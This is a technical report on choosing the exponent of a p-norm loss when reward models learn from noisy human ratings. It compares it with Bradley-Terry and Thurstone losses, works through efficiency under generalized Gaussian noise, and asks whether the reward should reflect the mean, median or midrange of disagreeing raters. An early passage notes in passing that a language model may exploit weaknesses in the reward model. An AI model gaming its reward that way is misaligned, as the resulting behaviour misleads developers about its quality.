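# Choosing the shape parameter of a p-norm loss when reward models are learned from noisy human ratings

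## Reward models, human ratings and the noise a loss function assumes

A reward model is trained on human judgments to give an AI system's output a numerical score. Developers use one when they want a quality that people recognise easily but cannot write down as a rule, such as tact or clarity in a chatbot's answer. A training run produces far more answers than people could read, so the reward model learns from a limited number of human judgments and then scores new outputs automatically.

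Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is built around this idea. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It is now one stage of a longer process that also includes imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

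Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a single number. Here, r(A) denotes the number the reward model gives to response A; the notation omits the prompt.

Errors in that number matter because the third step searches for whatever scores well. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its main title with Lambert's book, write the goal of the third step as

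average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the language model may drift a long way from where it started and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of getting better. The penalty limits this damage, but it cannot correct the scores. If a handful of careless ratings has pulled the reward model off course, the AI system trains on the distorted scores.

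### Ratings and comparisons

Reward models learn from two kinds of human judgment. A rating is a score one person gives one output on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. A comparison is one person's judgment of which of two outputs is better. Liu and colleagues give an example of a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a current source. The data point records only that the person preferred the second answer.

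Reward models are more often trained on comparisons than on ratings. Lambert calls the reward model trained on comparisons the canonical one, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, says people often find comparing two responses easier than assigning a score, and do it more reliably. But a comparison doesn't record how good either response is. Someone who prefers A to B may think both are excellent or both are dreadful. As Lambert points out, adding a constant to every score leaves every predicted comparison unchanged, so a reward model can learn only differences between scores from comparisons. Ratings do fix the overall level of the scores, since adding 1 to every score of a model trained on a five-point scale shifts its prediction errors by a point. However, ratings also depend on each person's own sense of what a 4 means.

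The p-norm loss applies to ratings because it needs an error measured in points on a scale, which a single comparison does not provide.

### From one rating to a loss

A residual is the observed rating minus the predicted one. If a person rates a response 4 and the reward model predicts 3.4, the residual is 0.6.

Noise is the part of a rating that does not reflect the quantity the reward model is meant to capture. The rater may have hurried, misread the prompt, or applied a more generous standard than most. The residual differs from the noise whenever the model is wrong. If the right score for this response were 3.7, then 0.3 of the residual would be noise and the other 0.3 would be the reward model's own error. Only their sum is visible in the data, so we have to assume something about the noise to learn anything about the score.

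That assumption is a noise model, a probability distribution over errors of different sizes. The likelihood of a prediction is the probability (for a continuous scale, the probability density) that the noise model gives to the observed rating if the prediction is right. Under Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of one point, the prediction of 3.4 has a likelihood of 0.333 given the rating of 4, while a prediction of 3.0 would have a likelihood of 0.242. On this evidence, 3.4 is the better prediction. Maximum likelihood extends the same reasoning to the whole dataset by choosing the reward model under which all the ratings together are most probable.

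Multiplying thousands of small probabilities is awkward, so in practice we add their logarithms and flip the sign. The result is the negative log-likelihood, and lower is better. It is a natural choice of loss, the number that training minimises. For the two predictions above, it is 1.10 and 1.42. Under Gaussian noise, each figure is the sum of a constant, 0.92, and half the squared residual, which is 0.18 for the first prediction and 0.50 for the second. Minimising squared error therefore selects the same reward model as maximising a Gaussian likelihood.

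Using squared error therefore implies an assumption about raters, even when nobody intended one. Suppose a second person rates the same response 1. The new residual is −2.4, four times the size of the first. Squared error weights it sixteen times as heavily (5.76 against 0.36), whereas absolute error weights it four times as heavily. The heavier weight is right if ratings that far out are as rare as a Gaussian implies, because such a rating is then strong evidence that the prediction is too high, but it is far too large if raters quite often hit the wrong button.

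### The three standard recipes

Most reward models trained on human judgments follow one of these recipes or a close relative:

- Squared error on ratings: minimise the sum of the squared residuals.
- Bradley-Terry on comparisons: minimise the negative log-likelihood of the observed choices, with the logistic curve turning differences in reward into probabilities.
- Thurstone on comparisons: do the same with the Gaussian cumulative distribution in place of the logistic curve.

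The last two need a link function, the function that turns a difference in reward into the probability of preferring one output. For the Bradley-Terry model it is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

For the Thurstone model it is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian and s(A) and s(B) are the standard deviations of the noise on the two responses. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets the two formulas side by side in this form. If A scores 3.4 and B scores 2.4, Bradley-Terry gives A a 73% chance of winning. Thurstone gives 76% when both standard deviations equal 1. Little hangs on that gap, since each model measures reward in its own units and training will stretch or shrink the scores to suit.

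The s terms can represent some responses as more contentious than others, which the plain Bradley-Terry formula cannot do. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), the network predicts a standard deviation, s, for each response as well as a score. Simpler versions hold s fixed.

### Which noise goes with which recipe

The three standard recipes all come from maximum likelihood. Squared error and Thurstone assume Gaussian noise, and Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise.

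Some papers describe the noise in the Bradley-Terry model as Gumbel and others as logistic. "Gumbel" refers to the noise on each response, and "logistic" to the noise on the difference between two responses. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) explain the connection in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Each response has an underlying value to the person judging, and the judgment adds an independent draw of Gumbel noise to each value. (The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve, best known from the statistics of extreme events.) The person picks the response with the higher total. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws of equal scale follows a logistic distribution, whose cumulative curve gives the Bradley-Terry probability. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves that a more general probabilistic model reduces to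 Bradley-Terry when the difference in quality is logistic. In Thurstone's model, the noise is Gaussian both on each response and on the difference, because the difference of two independent Gaussians is also Gaussian.

A Bradley-Terry reward model assumes logistic noise, so it cannot be improved by relaxing a Gaussian assumption. The logistic distribution is not a generalized Gaussian for any value of p. Its tails fall roughly as they do at p = 1, but its centre is rounded, while the p = 1 density has a sharp peak.

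Results that connect the recipes can also mislead readers about the noise in human ratings. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) contains a bound showing that a small mean squared error on scores guarantees a small error in predicting which of two responses wins, since scores close to the truth have differences close to the truth. But the bound concerns the accuracy of the scores and doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the noise in people's judgments.

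The noise model behind a loss function should be judged by whether it weights large and small errors sensibly, not by whether it is literally true. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes Bradley-Terry training as logistic regression on reward differences and treats the model as a local approximation to a complicated process, without claiming that human values are logistic. Noise models for ratings are also approximations. If the prediction is 3.4 on a five-point scale, the only possible residuals are −2.4, −1.4, −0.4, 0.6 and 1.6, whereas a smooth bell curve also allows all the values in between.

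### A family with one adjustable number

The generalized Gaussian distribution makes that weighting adjustable. Its density at an error e is

f(e) = p / (2α Γ(1/p)) × exp(−(|e|/α)^p),

where the scale α sets the spread, the shape parameter p sets how peaked the curve is and how fast its tails fall, and the fraction in front (Γ is the gamma function) makes the total probability equal 1. At p = 2 the curve is the ordinary Gaussian. At p = 1 it is the Laplace distribution, with a sharp peak and heavier tails, and as p grows without limit it flattens into a uniform distribution. Maximum likelihood under this noise, with one p and one α for all ratings, amounts to minimising the p-norm loss, the sum over ratings of the absolute residual raised to the power p. In the earlier example, the stray rating of 1 weighs 16 times as much as the rating of 4 at p = 2, 8 times as much at p = 1.5, and 4 times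 as much at p = 1.

Subbotin (1923), in *On the Law of Frequency of Error*, introduced the family by showing that the axioms from which Gauss had derived the normal distribution also admit this wider class. Box and Tiao (1973), in *Bayesian Inference in Statistical Analysis*, used a family of this kind to examine how far conclusions depend on normal errors, and reanalyzed some of Darwin's data with the shape treated as unknown. The family is also called the exponential power, Subbotin or generalized error distribution, and its notation varies as much as its name.

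There is evidence that the choice of p can matter in regression. In *Linear Regression with Non-Normal Error Terms*, Zeckhauser and Thompson (1970) refitted straight lines to four sets of economic data, estimating p along with the line by maximum likelihood. The best values of p ranged from 0.45 to 0.675, well below the Laplace case (p = 1), and the slopes differed from their least-squares values by 1.8% to 9.3%. These results show that Gaussian errors can be a poor default for real data, but they don't indicate which p would suit ratings, because the samples were small (13 to 62 points) and national income, unlike a rating on a five-point scale, has no upper limit.

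Statisticians have moved p away from 2 for different reasons. Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, preferred to keep classical estimation and use a more realistic model rather than invent ad hoc robust methods. On that view, p describes the errors, and the data should determine it. *A pivotal transform for the high-dimensional location-scale model* (2025) notes that a statistician may instead assume an exponent between 1 and 2 for robustness, without believing that the errors follow that distribution. In that case, p should be judged by whether it improves the reward model, not by how well it fits the residuals. Box also warned against attending only to outliers and heavy tails when the problem may lie elsewhere, for instance in dependence between observations. Ratings are prone to such dependence because one person usually rates many responses.

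Someone setting out to train a reward model on ratings therefore faces a series of decisions, and the early ones constrain the later:

1. What should the reward represent when raters disagree? Squared error steers predictions towards the mean rating and absolute error towards the median, so p affects the target as well as the treatment of noise.
2. Do the ratings depart from Gaussian noise, and in what way? Heavy tails, lopsided errors and unequal noise between raters call for different responses.
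3. Which value of p should the loss use, and should it come from the residuals or from a deliberate choice made for protection?
4. How should training handle that loss? Below p = 1, for example, Zeckhauser and Thompson found that the likelihood had several separate ridges, so an optimiser could settle on the wrong one.
5. Would a different remedy, such as modelling each rater's habits, deal with the problem more directly?
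6. If some or all of the data are comparisons, which link function should replace the p-norm loss?
7. Did the change help, judged on human judgments that the reward model never saw in training and on the behaviour of the AI system trained with it?

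## From generalized Gaussian noise to the p-norm loss

The p-norm loss follows from the generalized Gaussian density in a few lines of algebra. The derivation omits a constant and a scale factor, which is valid only under certain conditions. Overlooking those conditions can lead to minimising the wrong objective.

### From the density to the loss

Take a dataset of N ratings and write eᵢ for the residual of rating i. If the reward model's predictions are right, each residual is a draw of noise with density

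f(eᵢ) = p / (2α Γ(1/p)) × exp(−(|eᵢ|/α)^p).

Suppose the draws are independent and share one p and one α. The likelihood of the whole dataset is then the product of N such densities. The fractions in front multiply together and the exponents add:

L = [p / (2α Γ(1/p))]^N × exp(−Σ(|eᵢ|/α)^p).

Taking the logarithm and flipping the sign gives the negative log-likelihood:

−log L = N log(2α Γ(1/p) / p) + (1/α^p) Σ|eᵢ|^p.

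The reward model's parameters affect this expression only through the residuals, which appear only in the second term. With p and α fixed, the first term is constant and 1/α^p is a positive multiplier, so neither changes which parameters are best. Maximising the likelihood over them is therefore the same as minimising Σ|eᵢ|^p.

The Gaussian example from the previous section is a special case. A standard deviation of one point corresponds to p = 2 and α = √2. The first term then comes to 0.92 per rating and the second to half the squared residual, as before. (Strictly, a p-norm is the p-th root of this sum. Taking the root doesn't move the minimum.)

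In practice nobody knows α in advance. Fortunately this doesn't matter as long as all the ratings share it. Write S for Σ|eᵢ|^p. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best scale for any given set of residuals:

α = (pS/N)^(1/p).

At p = 2 this says that the estimated noise variance is the mean squared residual. Zhai, Liang and Guo (2026), in *Shape-Adaptive Subspace-Constrained Quadratic Matrix Factorization*, a paper on fitting curved surfaces to noisy data, substitute this value back into the likelihood and obtain

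N log(2Γ(1/p)/p) + (N/p) log(pS/N) + N/p.

For a fixed p, this expression rises whenever S rises, so the reward model with the smallest S still minimises it. Zeckhauser and Thompson likewise noted that the scale has no effect on the best-fitting straight line. A developer can therefore choose p, minimise the p-norm loss, and work out α afterwards if needed.

### When the p-norm loss is no longer the likelihood

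The argument breaks down if the scale varies between ratings, for instance because some raters are more erratic than others. If rating i has its own scale αᵢ, the part of the negative log-likelihood that depends on the scales and residuals becomes

Σ [log αᵢ + |eᵢ|^p / αᵢ^p].

If we know the αᵢ, the log αᵢ terms are constants again, and we can use a weighted p-norm loss in which rating i has weight 1/αᵢ^p. If ratings of poems had twice the noise scale of ratings of factual answers, they would get a quarter of the weight at p = 2 and half at p = 1. *RLLP*, the p-norm regression routine in the IMSL numerical library, accepts weights for errors with known unequal variances. If the αᵢ are unknown and the network has to predict them, the log αᵢ terms must stay in the loss. Without them, training could push the loss towards zero by making every αᵢ very large, whatever the scores were.

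The argument also fails if p is unknown. The first term of the negative log-likelihood depends on p, and Zhai and colleagues stress that we cannot discard it when estimating p. The two residuals in the earlier example were 0.6 and −2.4. Their p-norm loss is 2.3 at p = 0.5, 3.0 at p = 1 and 6.1 at p = 2, so the smallest p looks best. If we divide every rating and prediction by 4, as a developer might to fit a five-point scale into a range of length one, the residuals become 0.15 and −0.6, and the losses become 1.16, 0.75 and 0.38. The largest p now looks best, although nothing about the raters has changed. Values of the p-norm loss at different p are therefore not comparable. This report covers the full likelihood with p unknown later, when it discusses estimating p.

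The scale also matters when training adds a penalty that doesn't depend on the residuals, as it often does. One example is weight decay, which discourages large network weights. The factor 1/α^p then sets the balance between fitting the ratings and keeping the penalty small. Someone who changes p without adjusting the penalty also changes this balance, and may attribute to the new p an improvement that came from the penalty's different relative weight.

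### How p changes the tails

Excess kurtosis is a convenient summary of how far each member of the family departs from a Gaussian. By the kurtosis formula in *Bayesian reference analysis for exponential power regression models* (2014), it equals

Γ(1/p) Γ(5/p) / Γ(3/p)² − 3,

which depends on p alone, since changing α stretches the curve without altering its form. The last column below gives the probability of an error more than three standard deviations from zero.

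| p | Named case | Excess kurtosis | Errors beyond 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 22.2 | 2.2% |
| 1 | Laplace | 3 | 1.4% |
| 1.5 | none | 0.76 | 0.69% |
| 2 | Gaussian | 0 | 0.27% |
| 4 | none | −0.81 | 0.0005% |
| ∞ | uniform | −1.2 | none |

Excess kurtosis rises steeply as p falls below 1 and changes little above p = 4. At p = 10 it is already −1.12, close to the uniform limit. The difference between p = 1 and p = 1.5 is therefore large in practice, while the difference between p = 10 and p = 20 is hardly visible.

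The generalized Gaussian's tails are heavy only in a relative sense. For every p above 0, the exponential in its density eventually shrinks faster than any power of the error grows, so all its moments are finite. The Student-t distribution, another standard model for data with outliers, has tails that fall only as a power of the error, so its higher moments are infinite. With six degrees of freedom, a Student-t has an excess kurtosis of 3, the same as the Laplace, but an error of at least ten standard deviations is 25 times as likely under the Student-t.

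This distinction matters less for ratings on a short scale than for incomes or share prices. If the noise has a standard deviation of one point and both ratings and predictions stay between 1 and 5, no residual can exceed four standard deviations. At that distance the Laplace tail is still slightly heavier than the Student-t tail, with 0.35% of errors lying further out, against 0.27% for the Student-t. The Student-t tail becomes heavier only at distances larger than any possible residual.

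*Bayesian reference analysis for exponential power regression models* points out that truncation may produce tails lighter than Gaussian, which correspond to p above 2. A bounded rating scale can have this effect, so human ratings do not necessarily call for p below 2, even though people make blunders.

### The pull of one rating

A single rating's effect on the fitted reward model depends on how fast its contribution to the loss changes as the prediction moves, not on how large that contribution is, because training adjusts the prediction until these changes cancel out. Each rating pushes the prediction toward itself with strength p|e|^(p−1), the size of the derivative of |e|^p with respect to the prediction. We call this the rating's pull.

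| p | Residual 0.5 | Residual 1 | Residual 2 | Residual 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.06 | 1.50 | 2.12 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 32 | 108 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because multiplying a whole row by a constant does not change the best fit. At p = 2, a rating three points away pulls six times as hard as one that is half a point away. The ratio is about 2.4 at p = 1.5 and 216 at p = 4. In the running example, the stray rating of 1 contributed sixteen times as much to the squared-error loss as the rating of 4 but pulls only four times as hard, and at p = 1 the two ratings pull equally hard.

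At p = 1, a rating's pull on the prediction is bounded because it does not grow with the residual. For any p above 1, the pull grows without limit as the residual grows. Between 1 and 2, it grows more slowly than the residual, so these values soften the effect of outliers without capping it.

An eight-point dataset in the documentation for IMSL's routine shows this effect. Most of the points lie near a gently rising line, but one, at x = 4 and y = 5, is well above it. The fitted slope is 0.50 at p = 1, 0.55 at p = 1.5, 0.75 at p = 2 and 0.87 at p = 2.5. As p rises, the line tilts further towards the outlier, whose residual falls from 2.50 to 1.96. If someone had mistyped that 5 as 50, the p = 1 line would still be optimal, because the point would still be above the line and its influence on the fit at p = 1 doesn't depend on how far above. The least-squares slope would jump from 0.75 to 4.5.

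Below p = 1, a rating's pull on the prediction weakens with distance. At p = 0.5, for example, a rating 3 points away has less than half the pull of one 0.5 points away. This could help if distant ratings are mostly mistakes, but the pull also grows without limit as a residual shrinks towards zero, so the prediction can get stuck at any rating it comes close enough to.

Suppose three people rate a response 1, 4 and 5, and the reward model must give it a single score at p = 0.5. Predicting 4 gives the minimum loss, 2.73. But 5 (loss 3.00) and 1 (loss 3.73) are also local minima, because a small step away from either increases the loss. An optimiser that starts near 1 will therefore stay there, and the model will fit the one person who disagreed with the other two. The separate ridges that Zeckhauser and Thompson found below p = 1 arose in the same way, each from lines passing exactly through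 a data point.

When p is at least 1, the loss is convex in the prediction, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. At p = 1, the minimum can be a flat stretch. For example, if two people rate a response 3 and 4, every prediction from 3 to 4 gives the same total absolute error. Above p = 1, the minimum is a single point. For a linear model, the loss is also convex in the coefficients. It is not convex in the weights of a neural network, which complicates optimization at every p, and a p below 1 adds further local minima.

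### What a wrong p costs

Bounded pull protects against outliers, but it wastes some information when the noise is Gaussian, because distant ratings are then informative and the loss gives them too little weight. The simplest case in which to measure this waste is estimating one number, the centre of a symmetric noise distribution, from n independent ratings.

The p-norm estimate is the value at which the pulls from above and below cancel. With a finite sample they cancel at slightly the wrong place, by an amount that depends on two things. One is how much the pull varies from rating to rating, which is p²E|e|^(2p−2), where E denotes an average over the noise. The other is how steeply the average pull changes as the estimate moves away from the true centre, which is p(p−1)E|e|^(p−2). A steep change pins the estimate down. Dividing the variation by the square of the steepness gives, for p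 above 1 and a large sample, a variance of 1/n times

V = E|e|^(2p−2) / ((p−1)² (E|e|^(p−2))²).

When p = 2, the estimate is the mean and V is the variance of the noise. As p falls towards 1, the estimate approaches the median and V approaches 1/(4f(0)²), where f(0) is the noise density at its centre.

Chen, So and Kuruoglu (2015), in *Variance Analysis of Unbiased Least ℓp-Norm Estimator in Non-Gaussian Noise*, worked this out for several kinds of noise. When the noise is generalized Gaussian with true shape p₀, the formula becomes

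V = α² Γ((2p−1)/p₀) Γ(1/p₀) / ((p−1)² Γ((p−1)/p₀)²),

and they prove that it is lowest exactly at p = p₀. That is what maximum likelihood would lead us to expect. The formula also gives the price of missing.

Under Laplace noise with α = 1, the median has V = 1 and the mean has V = 2, so the mean is 50% efficient and needs twice as many ratings to reach the same precision. For p = 1.5, the average of |e| is 1 and the average of |e|^(−1/2) is √π, so V = 1/(0.25π) = 1.27 and the efficiency is 79%. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the mean has V = 1, the median has V = π/2 = 1.57 (64% efficient), and p = 1.5 has V = 1.08 (93% efficient). The same calculation gives the rest of the table, which shows efficiency relative to the best p for each kind of noise.

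| True noise | Loss with p = 1 | p = 1.5 | p = 2 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ = 1 (Laplace) | 100% | 79% | 50% | 5% |
| p₀ = 1.5 | 83% | 100% | 91% | 30% |
| p₀ = 2 (Gaussian) | 64% | 93% | 100% | 60% |
| p₀ = 4 | 30% | 54% | 73% | 100% |

I̶f the noise is only moderately heavy-tailed, at p₀ = 1.5, squared error is still 91% efficient.

A perfectly chosen p would reach the same precision with about 9% fewer ratings, a modest gain for the effort of finding it. The choice of p matters more when the tails are heavier. At p₀ = 0.5, which is in the range Zeckhauser and Thompson estimated for their economic data, the mean has thirty times the variance of the median.

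The table also supports choosing a p between 1 and 2 when a developer believes the noise lies somewhere between Laplace and Gaussian but can't tell where. Choosing p = 2 loses half the information if the noise is Laplace, and choosing p = 1 loses 36% if it is Gaussian. With p = 1.5, the loss is 21% for Laplace noise and 7% for Gaussian noise. Chen and colleagues suggest p = 1 when the tails are heavy and their exact shape is unknown. That is sensible for the impulsive noise found in signal processing, but it loses a lot of information if the noise in the ratings turns out to be close to Gaussian.

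Simulations support the formula. With 50 observations, a true shape of 1.5 and 1,000 repetitions, Chen and colleagues found that the measured errors matched the predicted variance, and that p = 1.5 beat both p = 1 and p = 2. The formula became unreliable only for samples of about three observations or fewer. *Robust Subspace-Constrained Quadratic Models for Low-Dimensional Structure Learning* (2026) reports a related test on curves, in which losses matched to five noise shapes from 1 to 2 recovered the underlying curve. The paper recommends a smaller p for heavy-tailed noise and a larger p for light-tailed noise.

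The efficiencies in the table carry over unchanged from estimating a single centre to linear regression, where Chen and colleagues show that the same factor V multiplies the variances of all the coefficients. Tazik, Stafford and Braun (2025), in *Local Polynomial Lp-norm Regression*, find the same factor when fitting a smooth curve piece by piece. In their setting, p affects the variance of the fitted curve but not the leading term of its bias. These theorems concern classical regression, whereas a reward model built from a language model may have far more parameters than there are ratings, and its errors come partly from how it generalises to new responses. The table is a reasonable guide to which p makes better use of the ratings, but there is no reason to expect a reward model's accuracy to improve by the same percentages.

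A p below 2 can also help when the noise is not generalized Gaussian. Chen and colleagues considered a mixture in which 95% of errors come from one Gaussian and 5% from another with ten times the standard deviation, which roughly describes careful raters who occasionally slip. The best exponent was about 1.27. By their formula, compared with the estimate using that exponent, the mean has four times the variance and the median has only 17% more. A five-point scale leaves little room for errors that large unless the ordinary noise is very small, so the gain for real ratings would usually be smaller.

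A lower p also requires weaker assumptions about the tails of the noise distribution. *Composite Lp-quantile regression, near quantile regression and the oracle model selection theory* (Lin and Mou, 2025) studies a family of estimators that includes the p-norm fit. For p above 1, its large-sample results require only a finite moment of order 2(p−1), which means a finite variance at p = 2 and a finite average absolute error at p = 1.5. Ratings on a fixed scale always meet both conditions, so for them the argument for a lower p depends only on efficiency.

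All these efficiency figures assume symmetric noise. With such noise, the mean, the median and the p-norm estimates between them share the same target, the centre of the distribution, and p affects only their precision. Under asymmetric noise their targets differ, so precision alone can't determine which p is better.

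## Deciding what the reward should represent when raters disagree

Ratings are often skewed because people want different things from a response, and the model then learns different scores depending on p. A developer therefore has to decide what the score should mean before checking which p best fits the residuals, since that p may correspond to a summary of opinion that nobody would have chosen.

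### The summary each p selects

Suppose several people rate one response and the reward model can give it any score s. Minimising the p-norm loss gives the s with the smallest Σ|yᵢ − s|^p, where yᵢ is person i's rating. This score is the mean rating at p = 2 and the median at p = 1. As p grows, the largest residual dominates the sum, and the score approaches the midrange, halfway between the lowest and highest ratings. As p approaches 0, every non-zero residual adds about 1 to the loss regardless of its size, so the best score is the one that matches the most ratings, which is the mode.

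In practice, a reward model is trained on only one or a few ratings of each response and learns to score similar responses similarly. With enough data and a flexible enough network, it still learns the summary that corresponds to p, taken over the ratings that the whole pool of raters would give.

Suppose five people rate response A 4, 4, 4, 5 and 1, and response B 3, 3, 3, 5 and 5.

| p | Summary | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
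|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | most common rating | 4 | 3 | A |
| 1 | median | 4 | 3 | A |
| 1.5 | | 3.95 | 3.62 | A |
| 1.75 | | 3.77 | 3.74 | A |
| 1.8 | | 3.74 | 3.75 | B |
| 2 | mean | 3.6 | 3.8 | B |
| 4 | | 3.09 | 3.93 | B |
| ∞ | midrange | 3 | 4 | B |

The ranking flips between p = 1.75 and p = 1.8. A developer who lowered p from 2 to 1.5 to guard against heavy tails would also, perhaps without noticing, start training the AI system towards responses like A instead of ones like B.

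The median and the most common rating agree in this example, but they can differ. If five people rate a response 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, the best score is 3 at p = 1 and 1 at p = 0.5.

### Error or disagreement

Whether the flip is a problem depends on what the rating of 1 for response A means. If ratings scatter symmetrically around one true score, the 1 is probably a mistake, and a low p is appropriate because it gives the 1 little influence. The choice of p then mainly affects precision, and only the most common rating can miss the true score. For example, if ratings are symmetric around a true score of 3 but 3s are rarer than 2s and 4s, the most common ratings are 2 and 4.

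An unusually low rating may, however, reflect the rater's real opinion. Response A might contain a joke that four raters enjoyed and scored 4, while the fifth found it insulting and scored it 1. In that case the 1 is as accurate as the 4s, there is no single true score, and a low p suppresses a minority opinion.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish annotation errors, which come from carelessness, misread instructions or a faulty interface, from legitimate variation in how people judge. They cite Zhang and colleagues, who found disagreement in over 30% of examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. If that is typical, treating an outlying rating as a mistake will usually be wrong. The split is approximate, though, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart in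 practice.

A dataset can also determine what the reward represents before training starts. HelpSteer2's first release gave only the mean of several people's ratings for each response, which is the p = 2 summary, so training on those means with a lower p could not recover the median. A later release added the individual ratings.

### Mean, median or midrange

The main reason to use the mean is that it accounts for how strongly each rater prefers a response. Suppose the same five people rated both responses, in the order listed. Three of them rate B one point lower than A, the fourth rates the two equally, and the fifth rates B four points higher. The mean favours B because the fifth rater's four-point gain exceeds the other raters' total loss of three points. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that least-squares regression recovers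 this kind of average even when the model has no information about who is judging.

A deeper argument for averaging, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) use in *The Sign Estimator*, rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose individuals and society both have preferences over gambles that satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Then society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. But the theorem concerns utilities inferred from choices between gambles, and a rating of 4 out of 5 isn't obviously a utility in that sense.

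In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for rewards learned from comparisons. They show that a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, plus a constant, is essentially the only combination that ranks responses the same way under every set of rewards consistent with the comparisons. This rules out maximising the reward of the worst-off group, because adding ten points to all of one group's rewards changes none of its choices but can change which group is worst off. The argument is weaker for ratings, which also record how good each response is, unless raters use the scale differently, so that one person's 4 means the same as another's 3.

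The mean also depends on the spacing of the scale. B has the higher mean if all the steps are worth the same, but A would have the higher mean if the step from 3 to 4 were worth more than one and a half times as much as the others. A has the higher median either way, because the median depends only on the order of the ratings.

A second objection is that raters can exploit a summary that responds to intensity. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, studied how a conference should combine reviewers' scores when there is no true score to check against. Their loss has one exponent for a reviewer's errors across papers and another for combining reviewers, and it reduces to the p-norm loss when the two are equal. They set three requirements:

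- If all reviewers give a paper the same score, the combined score matches it.
- If one paper's scores, put in order, are each at least as high as another's, its combined score is not lower.
- No reviewer can pull the result closer to their own opinion by misreporting it.

Setting both exponents to 1, which gives the median, is the only choice that meets all three requirements. The ordinary p-norm loss with p above 1 fails the third. If two reviewers honestly score a paper 1 and 0, every p above 1 gives 0.5. The first reviewer can move the result to 1, the score they wanted, by reporting 2. A five-point scale limits such exaggeration but still lets someone who thinks a response deserves a 4 give it a 5.

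The median's resistance to extreme raters makes it insensitive to real differences. *No Agreement Without Loss* (Barceló, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) compares a paper scored 8, 8, 3 and 8 with one scored 8, 8, 9 and 8. Both have a median of 8, although the second scores at least as high in every position and much higher in one. At p = 1.5, their overall scores would be 7.5 and 8.1. Barceló and colleagues prove that any p above 1 separates such pairs, but that no continuous method can always do this while also respecting unanimity and being immune to misreporting.

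The median's immunity to misreporting also doesn't carry over straightforwardly to a reward model. Noothigattu and colleagues assume in their proof that reviewers agree on each paper's individual qualities, such as novelty, and differ only in how they weigh them. When Barceló and colleagues drop that assumption, the guarantee fails even at p = 1, and a very small misreport can bring a large gain. A reward model resembles this case because one rating affects the scores of many responses.

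Research on AI judges, which are language models prompted to score other models' outputs, gives some idea of how much the median's insensitivity reduces accuracy. When asked for a score from 1 to 9, a judge assigns a probability to each number. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares ways of summarising those probabilities. Across all settings, which included judging responses singly and in pairs, the mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 cases. The table gives accuracy at picking the better response in RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled pairs, when the judge scores each response separately without first writing out its reasoning. A tie counts as half right.

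| Judge and scale | Mode | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 1 to 9 | 84.0% | 84.6% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o, 1 to 99 | 81.7% | 85.2% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1 to 9 | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1 to 99 | 72.0% | 76.5% | 79.3% |

Most of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. On the nine-point scale, the median tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 29% for Llama. On the other pairs, it was about as accurate as the mean, and the finer scale narrowed the gap for both judges. These results are therefore better evidence against coarse scores than for the mean as a target. They also concern a single model's uncertainty about a score, which may be very different from disagreement between people.

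Few people defend using the most common rating to represent human opinion, since it makes a 51–49 split look like unanimity. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to AI judges trained on majority verdicts. They instead train judges to predict what share of people would prefer each response.

A large p is suitable when the score should not badly misrepresent anyone. For response A, the midrange of 3 is at most two points from any rating, whereas the median of 4 is three points from the lowest. But two raters determine the midrange, and the other three have no influence. A single mistaken rating can move the midrange by half the size of the error, and a rater can manipulate it as easily as the mean.

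A score close to everyone's rating also doesn't ensure that the response is acceptable to everyone. The midrange gives the highest and lowest ratings equal weight, so a response rated 1 and 5 scores 3, the same as a response that everyone rates 3. Someone who wants to avoid responses that a few people find terrible should penalise low ratings specifically. No value of p does this, because the p-norm loss treats errors in both directions alike.

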